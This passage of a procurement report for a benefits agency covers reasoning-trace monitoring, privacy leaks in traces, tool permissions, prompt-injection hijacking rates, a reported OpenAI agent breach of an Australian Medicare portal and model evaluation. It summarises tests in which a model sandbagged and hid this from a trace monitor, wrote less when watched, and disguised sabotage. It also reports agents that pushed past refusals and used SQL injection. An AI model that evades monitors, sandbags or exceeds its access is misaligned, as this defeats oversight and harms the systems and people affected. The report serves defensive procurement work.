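Monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer traces generally helped. But Astra's traces were less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because they were shorter, left out the evidence, and were more often empty or nearly empty. The difference was especially large at medium effort, so an agency that plans to rely on traces would have to test them at the effort level it bought.

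OpenAI then told the models to misbehave. In one test, Astra had to do real programming work while secretly carrying out sabotage, such as disabling monitoring. Monitors that could see its actions did much better here than monitors that saw only the trace. The two results are compatible because many of the ordinary tests were about what had influenced an answer, which may appear only in the reasoning, while sabotage has to happen through actions.

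Astra could also control what it wrote in its reasoning trace. Researchers gave models instructions for the trace, such as avoiding certain keywords. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

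This control can defeat a monitor that reads only traces. OpenAI instructed both models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told them to avoid detection, the trace monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server and mentioned that a monitor was reading its trace, without asking it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less in its trace, and the monitor missed more attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest effort levels had no reasoning text, only tool calls. A monitor with access to everything caught every attack on the decoy.

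In most of these tests Astra was following instructions to misbehave, so the tests show what it can do rather than what it usually does. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The trend also varies by developer. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's past models but, after adjusting for length, no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling its trace. Anthropic reported a slight increase in control for Claude Mythos 5.1.

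A buyer cannot yet rank vendors on their reasoning traces. Davies and Bearman checked the three developers' publications for five measures: outside access to traces, readability, faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss, and how much traces improve detection. No company reported all five, and the companies used different tests.

### Personal data in traces

Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, tested whether models keep personal data out of their reasoning when told to. They wrote 20 fictional user profiles, each with 26 items such as age and health conditions, and asked the models whether to share each item in eight situations. For example, a doctor's office may need a patient's age, but a restaurant does not. They told the models to use placeholders such as "<address>" in their reasoning. Across eight reasoning models, 19% to 78% of traces contained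 at least one real item. DeepSeek-R1 used placeholders most often, in about 5% of its traces.

When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers that kept private data private rose by an average of 9.85 percentage points, but the share of traces containing private data rose by 12.35 points. A benefits agency that raised the effort level might therefore get answers that reveal less private data and traces that contain more. Parts of a trace can also end up in the answer. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused a request correctly, then resumed reasoning in its visible answer and gave a person's age. Green and colleagues also found that a simple prompt injection could extract the trace.

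Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) report larger leakage figures in *Safer Reasoning Traces*. They put 11 types of personal data into prompts and tested each type 100 times on six models. The average leakage rate was 52.3% when they asked for the data directly and 86.3% when they also asked for step-by-step reasoning. For Llama 3.3, leaks of social security numbers rose from 4% to 100%. These rates probably overstate the risk in casework, because the prompts asked for the data and the step-by-step text was part of the requested output, not the model's native trace. The models are also old now.

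A reasoning model can also work out sensitive facts that no single record contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) covers agents that combine fragments of private information from several tools. On 1,000 test cases, switching on reasoning in four models cut the average leakage rate in final answers from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some sensitive conclusions appeared only in the trace. In the benefits office, a model might infer a pregnancy from a change in working hours and a clinic's address. If that inference appeared only in the trace, a caseworker who saw just the answer would not see it, but anyone with access to stored traces could.

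The agency could ask for traces without personal data, but some ways of producing them have drawbacks. Green and colleagues found that removing personal data from the reasoning before the model answered made the models less useful. Davies and Bearman warn that training a model by penalising certain content in its trace can teach it to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. A vendor can avoid both problems by filtering the copy that people read or store, though the filter will miss some data. Ahrend and colleagues compared several kinds of filter, from simple pattern matching to a language model acting as judge, and found that none worked best across all models.

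Most caseworkers probably do not need stored traces for routine work. The agency could show them a short explanation with links to the documents used, and restrict any fuller trace to people investigating errors.

### Can a trace serve as the reasons for an official decision?

This question has already come up in US federal procurement, where agencies use language models to evaluate bids. Federal rules for many competitive purchases require the responsible official to exercise independent judgment and document it. PubKGroup's commentary *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* argues that traces are "likely insufficient" to stand in for the agency's judgment because they "do not necessarily relate to the final output".

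Agencies already lose cases over poor documentation. SmallGovCon's *GAO Checks the Math* describes a November 2025 decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears challenges to federal contract awards. GAO upheld a challenge by Castro & Company against the Federal Election Commission on three grounds, all involving missing documentation. If an agency cannot show its rationale, GAO cannot find the decision reasonable.

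Disputes over AI have produced less legal precedent. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) covers a lawsuit by the contractor Trax that was still pending in August. An earlier challenger, Salient CRGT, alleged that a defence agency had used AI instead of people to evaluate bids. In January 2026 the GAO treated the allegations as abandoned and dismissed them. PubKGroup's view is therefore a prediction of how such a case would be decided.

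The prediction seems right, and better traces would not change that. The rule requires the official's judgment, but even a perfectly accurate trace would record how the model reached its recommendation. An official who signs without examining that recommendation has not exercised judgment. The agency also usually has only a summary of the trace, which it cannot compare with the original. Federal contract terms that call for a summary of a model's intermediate steps would not fix either problem.

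People's stated reasons, like traces, may not reflect how a decision was made. An official may decide on instinct and write respectable reasons afterwards, and courts accept those reasons without being able to observe the official's thinking. But a person who signs a decision takes responsibility for the stated reasons, can answer questions about them and can change the decision if the reasons turn out to be wrong. A trace can help the official draft those reasons, but the official then has to check them against the file and adopt them.

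Benefits decisions follow different rules from contract awards, and an agency's lawyers would need to check which rules apply, but the practical approach is similar. The notice to the household should give the income figure, its source, the rule and the calculation, so that the household can dispute each one. A notice that said only "The assistant's reasoning indicated excess income" would not give the household anything specific to dispute.

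### What an action log adds

Suppose the household is a mother and two children, and the older son has taken the part-time job. The assistant recommends ending benefits, and a caseworker approves. On appeal, the agency has both a trace summary and an action log.

| Question on appeal | Trace summary | Action log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant check the son's wages? | "Checked the household's wage records" | One wage query, for the mother only |
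| Which income limit did it look up? | "Applied the limit for this household" | Opened the policy manual's page for two people |
| Did a person review the result? | Nothing | A caseworker approved it nine seconds after it appeared |
| Why did it treat the payslip as a month's income? | A plausible account that may be wrong | Nothing |

The log proves that the assistant opened the wrong page of the manual and never looked up the son's wages. Both errors are grounds for reopening the case, regardless of the model's reasoning. The nine-second approval also casts doubt on whether the caseworker made an independent judgment. The trace summary contains none of this, and its first two statements would reassure a reader.

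A log is good evidence only if the software that runs the tools writes it and the assistant cannot alter it. A list of actions written by the model is still model output. The log should record each query's search terms and results, because the wage database may have changed by the time of the appeal. These details make the log sensitive too, so it needs access limits and a deletion date. Logging duties in EU law also concern recorded events.

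A careless reviewer can still draw the wrong conclusion from logs. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, a monitor could see that Astra had redirected a request to an unmonitored service, but Astra had presented the change as a permitted test and the monitor accepted that explanation.

Neither record establishes why the assistant made its recommendation. A better method is to rerun the case with one thing changed, as in the researchers' hint test. To test whether the "seems evasive" note mattered, the agency could run the file 50 times with the note and 50 times without it. If the assistant recommended ending benefits in 35 runs with the note and 15 without, the note very probably affects its recommendations in this case, even if no trace mentions it. The agency can run this test only if it has kept the documents, instructions and settings from the original decision and the vendor still offers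 the same model.

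## Tool access: permissions, approvals and records

When the assistant misread the household's income, it could only recommend ending the benefits, and a caseworker had to approve the decision. If the integrator had connected it to the payment system without that approval step, the same mistake could have stopped the payments before anyone opened the file. The agency can also control tool access more precisely than reasoning effort, because ordinary software can refuse a forbidden action every time, while an effort level only loosely guides how much a model reasons.

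### How a tool call works

A model cannot open a case file itself, so it writes a request that names a tool and supplies the inputs, such as a wage query for one person and one month. The integrator's software checks whether the assistant has permission. If it does, the tool runs, usually by contacting another server with a password or digital key. The software then adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model either makes another tool request or answers the caseworker. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) shows this as a loop that may run several times for one request from the caseworker.

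| Stage | A failure in the benefits office | A control |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes a call | It requests the mother's wages, although the son took the job | A caseworker compares the query with the question |
| Software checks permission | It confirms that the assistant may search case files, but not which file | The software checks the case number as well as the tool |
| The tool runs | The letter service posts a letter but times out, so the software tries again and the household gets two | Each request carries a reference number, and the service rejects repeats |
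| The result returns to the model | An uploaded letter contains instructions for the assistant | The software limits what the assistant can do next |

The permission check is the only stage that need not depend on the model's judgment. If integrators instead put the access rule in the system prompt, such as "open only the assigned case", the model will usually follow it, but a mistake or malicious instructions in a document can lead the model to ignore it.

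The results a tool returns are the hardest part of tool access to secure. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), current agents generally receive the developer's instructions and outside data as a single input. An attacker can therefore write data that looks like an instruction and get the agent to carry out the attacker's task. CAISI calls this agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection.

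### What a permission should distinguish

Separating reading from writing is a sensible start, but reading can still cause harm if the assistant can send information out, for example through a web search. If it searches for a claimant's name, street and clinic, the search company receives private information even though the assistant changed nothing.

Write permissions cover actions with very different consequences. A caseworker can delete a mistaken draft but can't recall a letter the household has already read. Staff may be able to restore a payment in minutes, but a family that missed its rent in the meantime could still face eviction. The agency should judge whether an action is reversible by its effect on the household rather than by whether the database can undo it.

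Permissions also depend on whose account the assistant uses. If it signs in as the caseworker, it can do everything she can, and the records attribute its actions to her. *Back to the Future*, by two NIST identity specialists, warns that sharing credentials this way leaves gaps in accountability. If the assistant instead has its own account with access to all of the agency's 30,000 files, a caseworker who may open only 80 of them can ask it about any of the others. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

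NIST's specialists recommend giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it. One way to apply this is to let the assistant open a file only if it belongs to all of these sets:

files the caseworker may open ∩ files the assistant may open ∩ files the task needs

With 80 files in the first set, 30,000 in the second and one in the third, the assistant can open at most one file.

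This rule does not cover what the assistant infers by combining records. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation should decide whether a user may see an answer an agent has assembled from several sources. A caseworker may be entitled to see a change in someone's working hours and a clinic's address, but not to learn of the pregnancy they suggest when combined. File permissions alone will not prevent the assistant from revealing it.

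The key that the assistant uses to access other services also needs limits. NIST's specialists warn that anyone who obtains a long-lived key can use it, and that organisations often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A safer key would expire at the end of the caseworker's session and work with only one service.

### Three grants for the benefits assistant

Suppose the agency lets the assistant search only the case file the caseworker has open. The assistant can misread the file, and a doctored letter can distort its answer, but the harm is limited to one household and the caseworker sees the answer before it has any effect. The narrow permission is the main control. The integrator's software should take the case number from the caseworker's screen and attach it to every query, so the model cannot substitute another. The permission should end when the caseworker closes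 the file.

Letting the assistant search all case files exposes other households' records, and letting it search the web means it may read text from anyone who can publish a page. The combination is worse, because a hostile page could instruct the assistant to look up claimants and include their details in its next web search. The strongest control would be to block access to the open web in any session that can access case files.

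If caseworkers need the web tool and case files at the same time, the agency can restrict the tool to a list of official sites and cap how many files the assistant opens. With a cap of 50 files a day for each caseworker, a hijacked session could expose at most 50 households that day, instead of 30,000. The software could also end a task after ten minutes or three refused requests. NIST's specialists note that agents can unpredictably try several routes to a goal, so an assistant that is refused may simply try another route.

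An assistant with permission to send letters and change payments can affect households directly, and a single misunderstanding could affect hundreds of them within hours. Human approval is most useful for these actions. The caseworker should see the exact letter, or the old and new payment amounts, along with the documents behind the change. The software must then carry out exactly what she approved, and the model must not be able to alter the amount afterwards.

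Requiring approval for every tool call would defeat the purpose, because people who are asked too often learn to click "allow" without reading. NIST's specialists compare this to an attack in which criminals send a user so many login prompts that the user eventually accepts one. If the benefits office's assistant handles 1,000 cases a day and makes six tool calls per case, staff would face 6,000 requests a day. Reviewing them properly, at three minutes each, would take 300 hours. At nine seconds each, the review would take 15 hours and catch very little. If the agency required approval only for letters and payment changes, and there were 100 of those a day, careful review would take five hours.

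Approvers will still miss some errors, so the agency also needs limits that do not depend on them. It could cap each change at $200 a month and the total at 50 changes a day. The assistant could then alter at most $10,000 in monthly payments before a supervisor had to step in. The agency could also hold every payment cut until the next working day, so staff have time to cancel a mistake before it affects the household.

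Reading logs promptly can shorten these harms, but logs do not prevent them. The log should show each query, its result, the permission decision, the account used and the approver, and it should include refused calls. A sudden run of refused calls may be the earliest sign that someone has hijacked the assistant or that it is trying to get around a block.

### How often hijacking succeeds

CAISI's best-known hijacking test, published in January 2025, shows how much the result depends on who writes the attacks. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated offices, banks, travel services and chat channels built by researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task and came across planted instructions to do something else. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking.

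The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the simulated office tasks and testing them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. These attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the system.

That model is now two years old, and its rates are no guide to current products. The gap between the rates is still a good reason to distrust a vendor's test that uses only published attacks.

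Averages can also mislead. CAISI looked at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's five largest files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely by task. Running a malicious script was easy to induce and very damaging. The attack on the files would also have done great harm, but it seldom worked. A benefits agency should want separate success rates for attacks that add a false note and attacks that stop a payment.

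Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

When CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With *p* = 0.57, the formula gives practically 100%. Some attacks probably failed nearly every time against some tasks, however often CAISI repeated them. The formula therefore overstates the danger when an attacker repeats one weak attack, but it may be more accurate for an attacker who varies the text.

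Attack success rates are far lower for newer models. With safeguards on, attacks through web pages succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who uploaded 100 varied letters would have about a 39% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent and letters worked as well as web pages. The Decoder reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, the best result so far. That result is still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, assuming the scenarios resemble the attacks the agency would face. A buyer should ask whether the testers tailored their attacks to the model and how many attempts they made.

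An agency's exposure still depends on the model behind the product. About a year after its first test, CAISI reported in a follow-up that DeepSeek's models remained more vulnerable than leading US models. If an integrator lets Microsoft's router use DeepSeek's models, the agency's exposure could therefore change from one request to the next.

The newest rates look acceptable for an assistant that only reads one file. They are too high for an assistant that can change payments without approval, because a dishonest claimant can upload as many documents as the agency will accept.

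### The Medicare portal breach

An agent can also exceed its permissions without being attacked. In June 2026, OpenAI's researchers had an agent look into public spending on medicines. According to the Australian prime minister's account in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal held non-sensitive information, and the government had found no evidence that the agent reached personal data.

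Documents tabled in parliament in November give more detail. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the breach in the early morning of 19 June. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then turned to the Medicare portal, run by the agency Services Australia.

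In an email to Services Australia, OpenAI said that the model, with no account or password, had used the portal's public interface to run commands on the server. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted data, or kept access to the system. Services Australia later confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

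Before that email became public, some security researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's archived code sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no login. The files the agent allegedly wrote might have been chart images that the portal routinely created. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

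The agent probably needed no password because the entrance was open. But OpenAI itself described the agent making the server carry out instructions, and the open entrance does not explain how it did that. Given the email and the confirmed vulnerability, "just reading a website" is hard to defend as a full account, although the exact technique remains unclear.

The breach also shows that a "read-only" label may not limit what a web tool can do. OpenAI had given the agent a research task, but a request to a badly protected server can make that server run commands or create files. A list of approved sites might not have helped, because a Medicare statistics portal is an obvious source for research on medicine spending. The web tool would also have needed limits on the kinds of request it could send and a rule to stop after repeated refusals. Martin reports that, according to the prime minister,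 the portal repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks.

This may not have been an isolated case. Martin also reports that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found agents using real attack techniques against other sites in May and June while doing routine data retrieval. The techniques included SQL injection, which hides database commands in ordinary input. Transluce linked the agents to groups that others had attributed to OpenAI, and OpenAI said much of the activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

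Both OpenAI and the Australian government were slow to detect the breach. OpenAI documented it by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, during a review of billions of past agent runs. The company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia on 10 September, and staff there noticed the message the next day. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. The prime minister's department responded with its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which covers reporting obligations and the government's own cyber security.

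Coker quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who concludes that organisations should assume they cannot see what their agents do unless they monitor the agents while they are running. That seems right for the benefits agency, which has far fewer engineers than OpenAI. An alert after three refused requests would cost little and would not require anyone to understand the model's reasoning.

### Guidance written for agents

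Several public bodies and security groups have started to write guidance on these permissions. Booth and colleagues wrote a concept paper for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. A buyer cannot use the February 2026 draft as a standard because it consists mostly of questions. For example, they ask how to establish least privilege, meaning the smallest set of permissions a task needs, when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. They also ask how to tie an agent's action to a person's approval and how to keep tamper-proof logs.

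The paper lists technical standards that the NCCoE might use, including OAuth and the Model Context Protocol. OAuth is a widely used system that issues tokens that give software limited access. The Model Context Protocol is a common way to connect models to tools, and it relies on OAuth for permissions. These standards can carry a rule such as "this assistant may read case 4471 for ten minutes", but somebody still has to write it.

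The proposed project would only partly cover the benefits assistant. It would include agents inside an organisation, even those that recommend decisions, but not systems that only retrieve documents for a model to use in its answer. An assistant that changes payments would therefore be covered, but one that searches a single case file might not be.

Progress since February has been slow. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), offers a summary of the comments and still invites more. NIST's control overlays for agents are a separate effort.

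*Back to the Future*, which draws on those comments, is more practical. It warns against shared credentials, permanent keys and constant approval requests, and recommends running agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. It also points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth that allows much finer permissions. The agency could use it to authorise a letter in one case without granting access to the whole letter service. However, the post is advice and creates no duty for vendors.

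OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, gives clearer design rules. Its 2025 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications includes "excessive agency", which it traces to unnecessary functions, permissions or autonomy. It advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, run actions with the user's own permissions and require human approval for high-impact actions. It also advises them to enforce permissions in the system that receives the request instead of relying on the model. For the benefits office, this would mean the payment system itself rejects a change above the limit, even if the integrator's software lets it through.

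Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 for managers as well as engineers. The framework advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, and to require a person's approval at set checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions. This advice comes closest to the distinction the benefits agency needs. A general framework cannot cover the agency's specific risks, such as a family losing its home because of a one-day gap in payments, so the agency has to draw up its own list of irreversible actions and give it to the integrator before anyone connects the tools.

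## Testing the configuration bought and detecting later changes

Once the agency has settled the effort range, tools and approval rules, it needs to know how often the resulting assistant gets a case wrong. It can't rely on the model's published scores for this, because they come from other configurations. Chlebus summarizes the problem in the NVIDIA slides *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations* as "same model + different setup = different numbers". Even test results for the right configuration can go out of date. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic made three changes that lowered the quality of its programming agent, all to the software around its models rather than to the models themselves.

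### What a test report has to state

A test report should let another tester repeat the test and get roughly the same result. *Best Practice* (2026) gives the fullest current advice on this. It was written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes with ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. The list of settings to record in *Best Practice* overlaps heavily with the settings an integrator controls.

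| What to state | Why the result is hard to use without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and host | Hosts can serve the same model with different context lengths or lower numerical precision |
| Reasoning effort | GPT-oss-120b's rate of safe responses in long documents ran from 12% at low effort to 63% at high |
| Token limit | A model that runs out of tokens while reasoning gives no answer |
| Tools | A model with web access can look up the test's answers |
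| Instructions | One safety instruction raised Qwen3-8B's score under attack from 52.0% to 90.8% |
| Safeguards | Web-page attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without added safeguards and 0.5% with them |
| Number of attempts | Trying each attack 25 times raised the success rate in CAISI's hijacking test from 57% to 80% |

The token limit is easy to overlook. NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* warns testers to raise it significantly for reasoning models. If they don't, they have to decide how to score answers that were cut off. Suppose a model is given 100 questions, hits the limit on 20 and gets 72 of the other 80 right. It scores 72% if the tester counts the unfinished answers as wrong, and 90% if the tester drops them.

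The number of attempts can flatter a model even more. Some tests count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. An assistant that gets a given case right 70% of the time would, over five independent attempts, succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8%.

A household gets one attempt. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) adds that two agents with the same average can fail in different ways. One may always fail on the same kind of case, which the agency could send to a person, while another may fail on different cases each time, so the agency wouldn't know which ones to send.

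A score also needs a margin of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scored 87% might be no better. ISED also wants testers to disclose their ties to the developer. For the agency, that includes an integrator that tests its own product.

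### How far guidance and published tests go

The US guidance on this subject is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* as a voluntary draft, open for comment until 31 March, and invited procurement specialists to respond. It still appears to be a draft. The International Network's guidance from July links to the January version, and NIST's list of updates up to late November includes no final version, though the list is weak evidence because it also omits the January draft.

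The draft covers much of what a buyer needs. According to the Princeton comment, it includes practices on documenting test settings, choosing the number of attempts, sharing the details of an evaluation and qualifying claims based on it. It treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft also warns that higher reasoning effort can inflate scores and that internet access during a test can undermine the result. A contract could require the vendor to follow the draft, but it should then name the January version, because a final text may differ.

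The International Network addresses effort more directly, telling evaluators to report the effort setting next to the results and to state whether safeguards were on or off, and why. However, its guidance mainly covers tests in which a model answers questions and software grades the answers. The guidance leaves out safeguard testing and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agents, although the Network says many of the practices also apply to agents. The benefits assistant is an agent, so the agency itself would have to add tool permissions and approval rules to the list.

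Independent testers already follow some of this advice. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave "Claude Fable 5.2 (max)" a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index. The label specifies the version and effort level the score applies to, so an integrator that runs Fable 5.2 at medium effort should not quote it.

The UK AI Security Institute disclosed more in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. The institute states that it had switched safeguards off, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error had given the models extra starting access. These details let readers see that the result shows what the models can do without safeguards or defenders, but not how likely a customer's copy, with safeguards on, would be to do the same.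 The setup error is awkward for the institute, and a vendor might well have left it out of a sales document.

Developers' system cards vary in how they report settings. Anthropic reported Fable 5's vending-machine results by effort level, so it could correct its mistake about which level did best. Press accounts of cards can omit the settings, as VentureBeat's did with the safeguards on Opus 4.8. A buyer should ask for the card itself and check the settings behind each figure before comparing two vendors.

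### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the assistant gives a wrong recommendation in 2% of cases, and the agency wants to know whether a cheaper setting would double that to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two settings are equally good. It also wants an 80% chance, which statisticians call the power of the test, of noticing a real doubling. The number of cases to run at each setting is

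*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two failure counts would vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference the agency wants to detect, so detecting small differences takes many more tests.

If an employee takes ten minutes to check each answer, testing one configuration takes 190 hours. Testing all 384 configurations of the assistant would require about 438,000 cases and 73,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of one person's work. Smaller tests take less time but provide weaker evidence. A vendor that demonstrates 100 cases without an error has shown only that the failure rate is probably below about 3%.

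The agency can reduce the number of cases it needs by running the same ones at both settings. If every case that fails at the first setting also fails at the second, about 390 cases are enough, because any new failure must come from the change. If the failures at the two settings are unrelated, using the same cases does not reduce the number needed. The actual number will fall between these two extremes, since the Princeton researchers found that the same agent often produces different outcomes when given the same task under identical conditions.

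Running 114 cases ten times each shows a lot about how the configuration handles those 114 households but little about how it handles others, so it is no substitute for running 1,140 different cases. CAISI's guide to benchmark statistics, AI 800-3, uses a method that can separate variation between questions from variation between runs. CAISI tested the method on results from 22 models and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

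### Which configurations to test

Three configurations would cover most of what the agency has to worry about:

- The default, because most people never change it. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in its programming agent, most users stayed on the new level even after the company added notices and a selector.
- The cheapest, which usually means the lowest permitted effort or a router set to minimise cost. An integrator on a fixed price has a reason to drift towards it.
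- The most permissive, with every tool on and the fewest approvals, because a mistake there does the most damage. The agency should run this one against invented households and a dummy payment system.

At 1,140 cases each, the three need 3,420 cases and 570 hours of checking. Using past cases with settled outcomes would cut the hours sharply, because software can compare the assistant's recommendation with the final decision. Staff should then read the mismatches and some of the matches. In one customer-service test, the Princeton researchers analysed full transcripts and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which the final scores did not show.

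Testing the lowest and highest effort levels does not guarantee that the levels between them are safe, because performance does not always rise or fall steadily with effort. The simplest solution is to disable any untested setting. If caseworkers can select an untested effort level from a menu, the agency can ask the administrator to remove that option.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The best-documented case of a product changing after purchase is Claude Code. Users complained in early 2026 that it had become worse. Its developer, Anthropic, investigated and reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it had traced the complaints to three changes.

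| Change | In effect in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the product less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| An instruction to keep text between tool calls and final answers short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

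The change in default effort was therefore one of three causes. Anthropic had lowered the default because the model sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the screen seemed frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. After the complaints, Anthropic called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and raised the default to xhigh for Opus 4.7 and high for its other models.

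Anthropic says it explained the new default in a message inside the product, but Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression*, an unsigned blog post, calls the change quiet and dates it a day earlier. The post also points to a fourth change, on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 moved from fixed reasoning budgets to adjusting how long it reasons on each turn. Anthropic does not list that change among the causes, and an unsigned post is weak evidence that it was one. That change would still matter to anyone testing the model, because a baseline recorded under fixed budgets would not be comparable with later results.

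The changes affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit, but never Anthropic's API. An agency whose integrator had built its assistant on the SDK would have found nothing wrong if it had sent test questions straight to the API. The agency has to test the assistant through the same screens and software that caseworkers use.

Even then, most tests would have missed the bug, because it appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. From that point on, the model kept losing its record of why it had done things. A caseworker who returned to an open file after lunch would have triggered the bug, but short questions asked in fresh sessions never would have.

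Anthropic's own checks missed the problems at first. The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of software test, and took more than a week to track down. Weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the instruction to write less. Engineers found its effect only when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. A buyer would struggle to do better at detecting small effects. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, the buyer would need to test about 1,770 cases before the change and as many after it to notice a fall to 87%.

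### Pinning a version, and what pinning leaves open

The usual protection against unwanted change is version pinning. The integrator requests an exact, dated release of the model instead of a name such as "latest", which the developer can reassign to a new release. Pinning would have protected an agency from the switch to GPT-6 that ChatGPT users on "Latest" experienced. With a router, the integrator can partly achieve this by restricting the list to one model, or at least by recording which model answered each request.

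Pinning a version fixes little besides the model itself. All three changes to Claude Code affected people who stayed on the same model. The developer or host can also change how it serves the model. The International Network warns that faulty software, a wrong configuration or lower numerical precision can degrade a model in ways that averages don't show. It considers this a particular risk for organisations that run models on their own servers, so an agency that hosts an open-weight model to avoid the developer's changes can introduce others itself. The Network advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps.

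Staying on an old version is also risky, because newer models resist prompt injection far better. An agency that still reads uploaded letters with a 2024 model because it tested that one is probably less safe than an agency that upgraded and tested again.

Eventually the developer retires the version. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes a recent example. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated 29 September 2025 would retire on 30 November, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. That was 61 days' notice for a model that would be about 14 months old at retirement. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation service, which customers used to run tests, to close on 30 November too. A customer that kept its test cases there had to move them when it might also be replacing a model.

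Sixty-one days' notice leaves little time to replace a model. Suppose the integrator spends two weeks adapting its instructions to the new model, and two reviewers then spend three weeks on the 190 hours of checking. If the new model fails, the agency has less than four weeks to fix the problem or find another model. It has even less time if the integrator doesn't pass on the notice the day it arrives. A federal contract clause now gives US agencies rights to test and to be notified, but an integrator cannot keep a model running after the developer has withdrawn it. Law Zava advises listing every model a contract depends on, with its retirement date, before the notice arrives.

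### Retesting against a baseline

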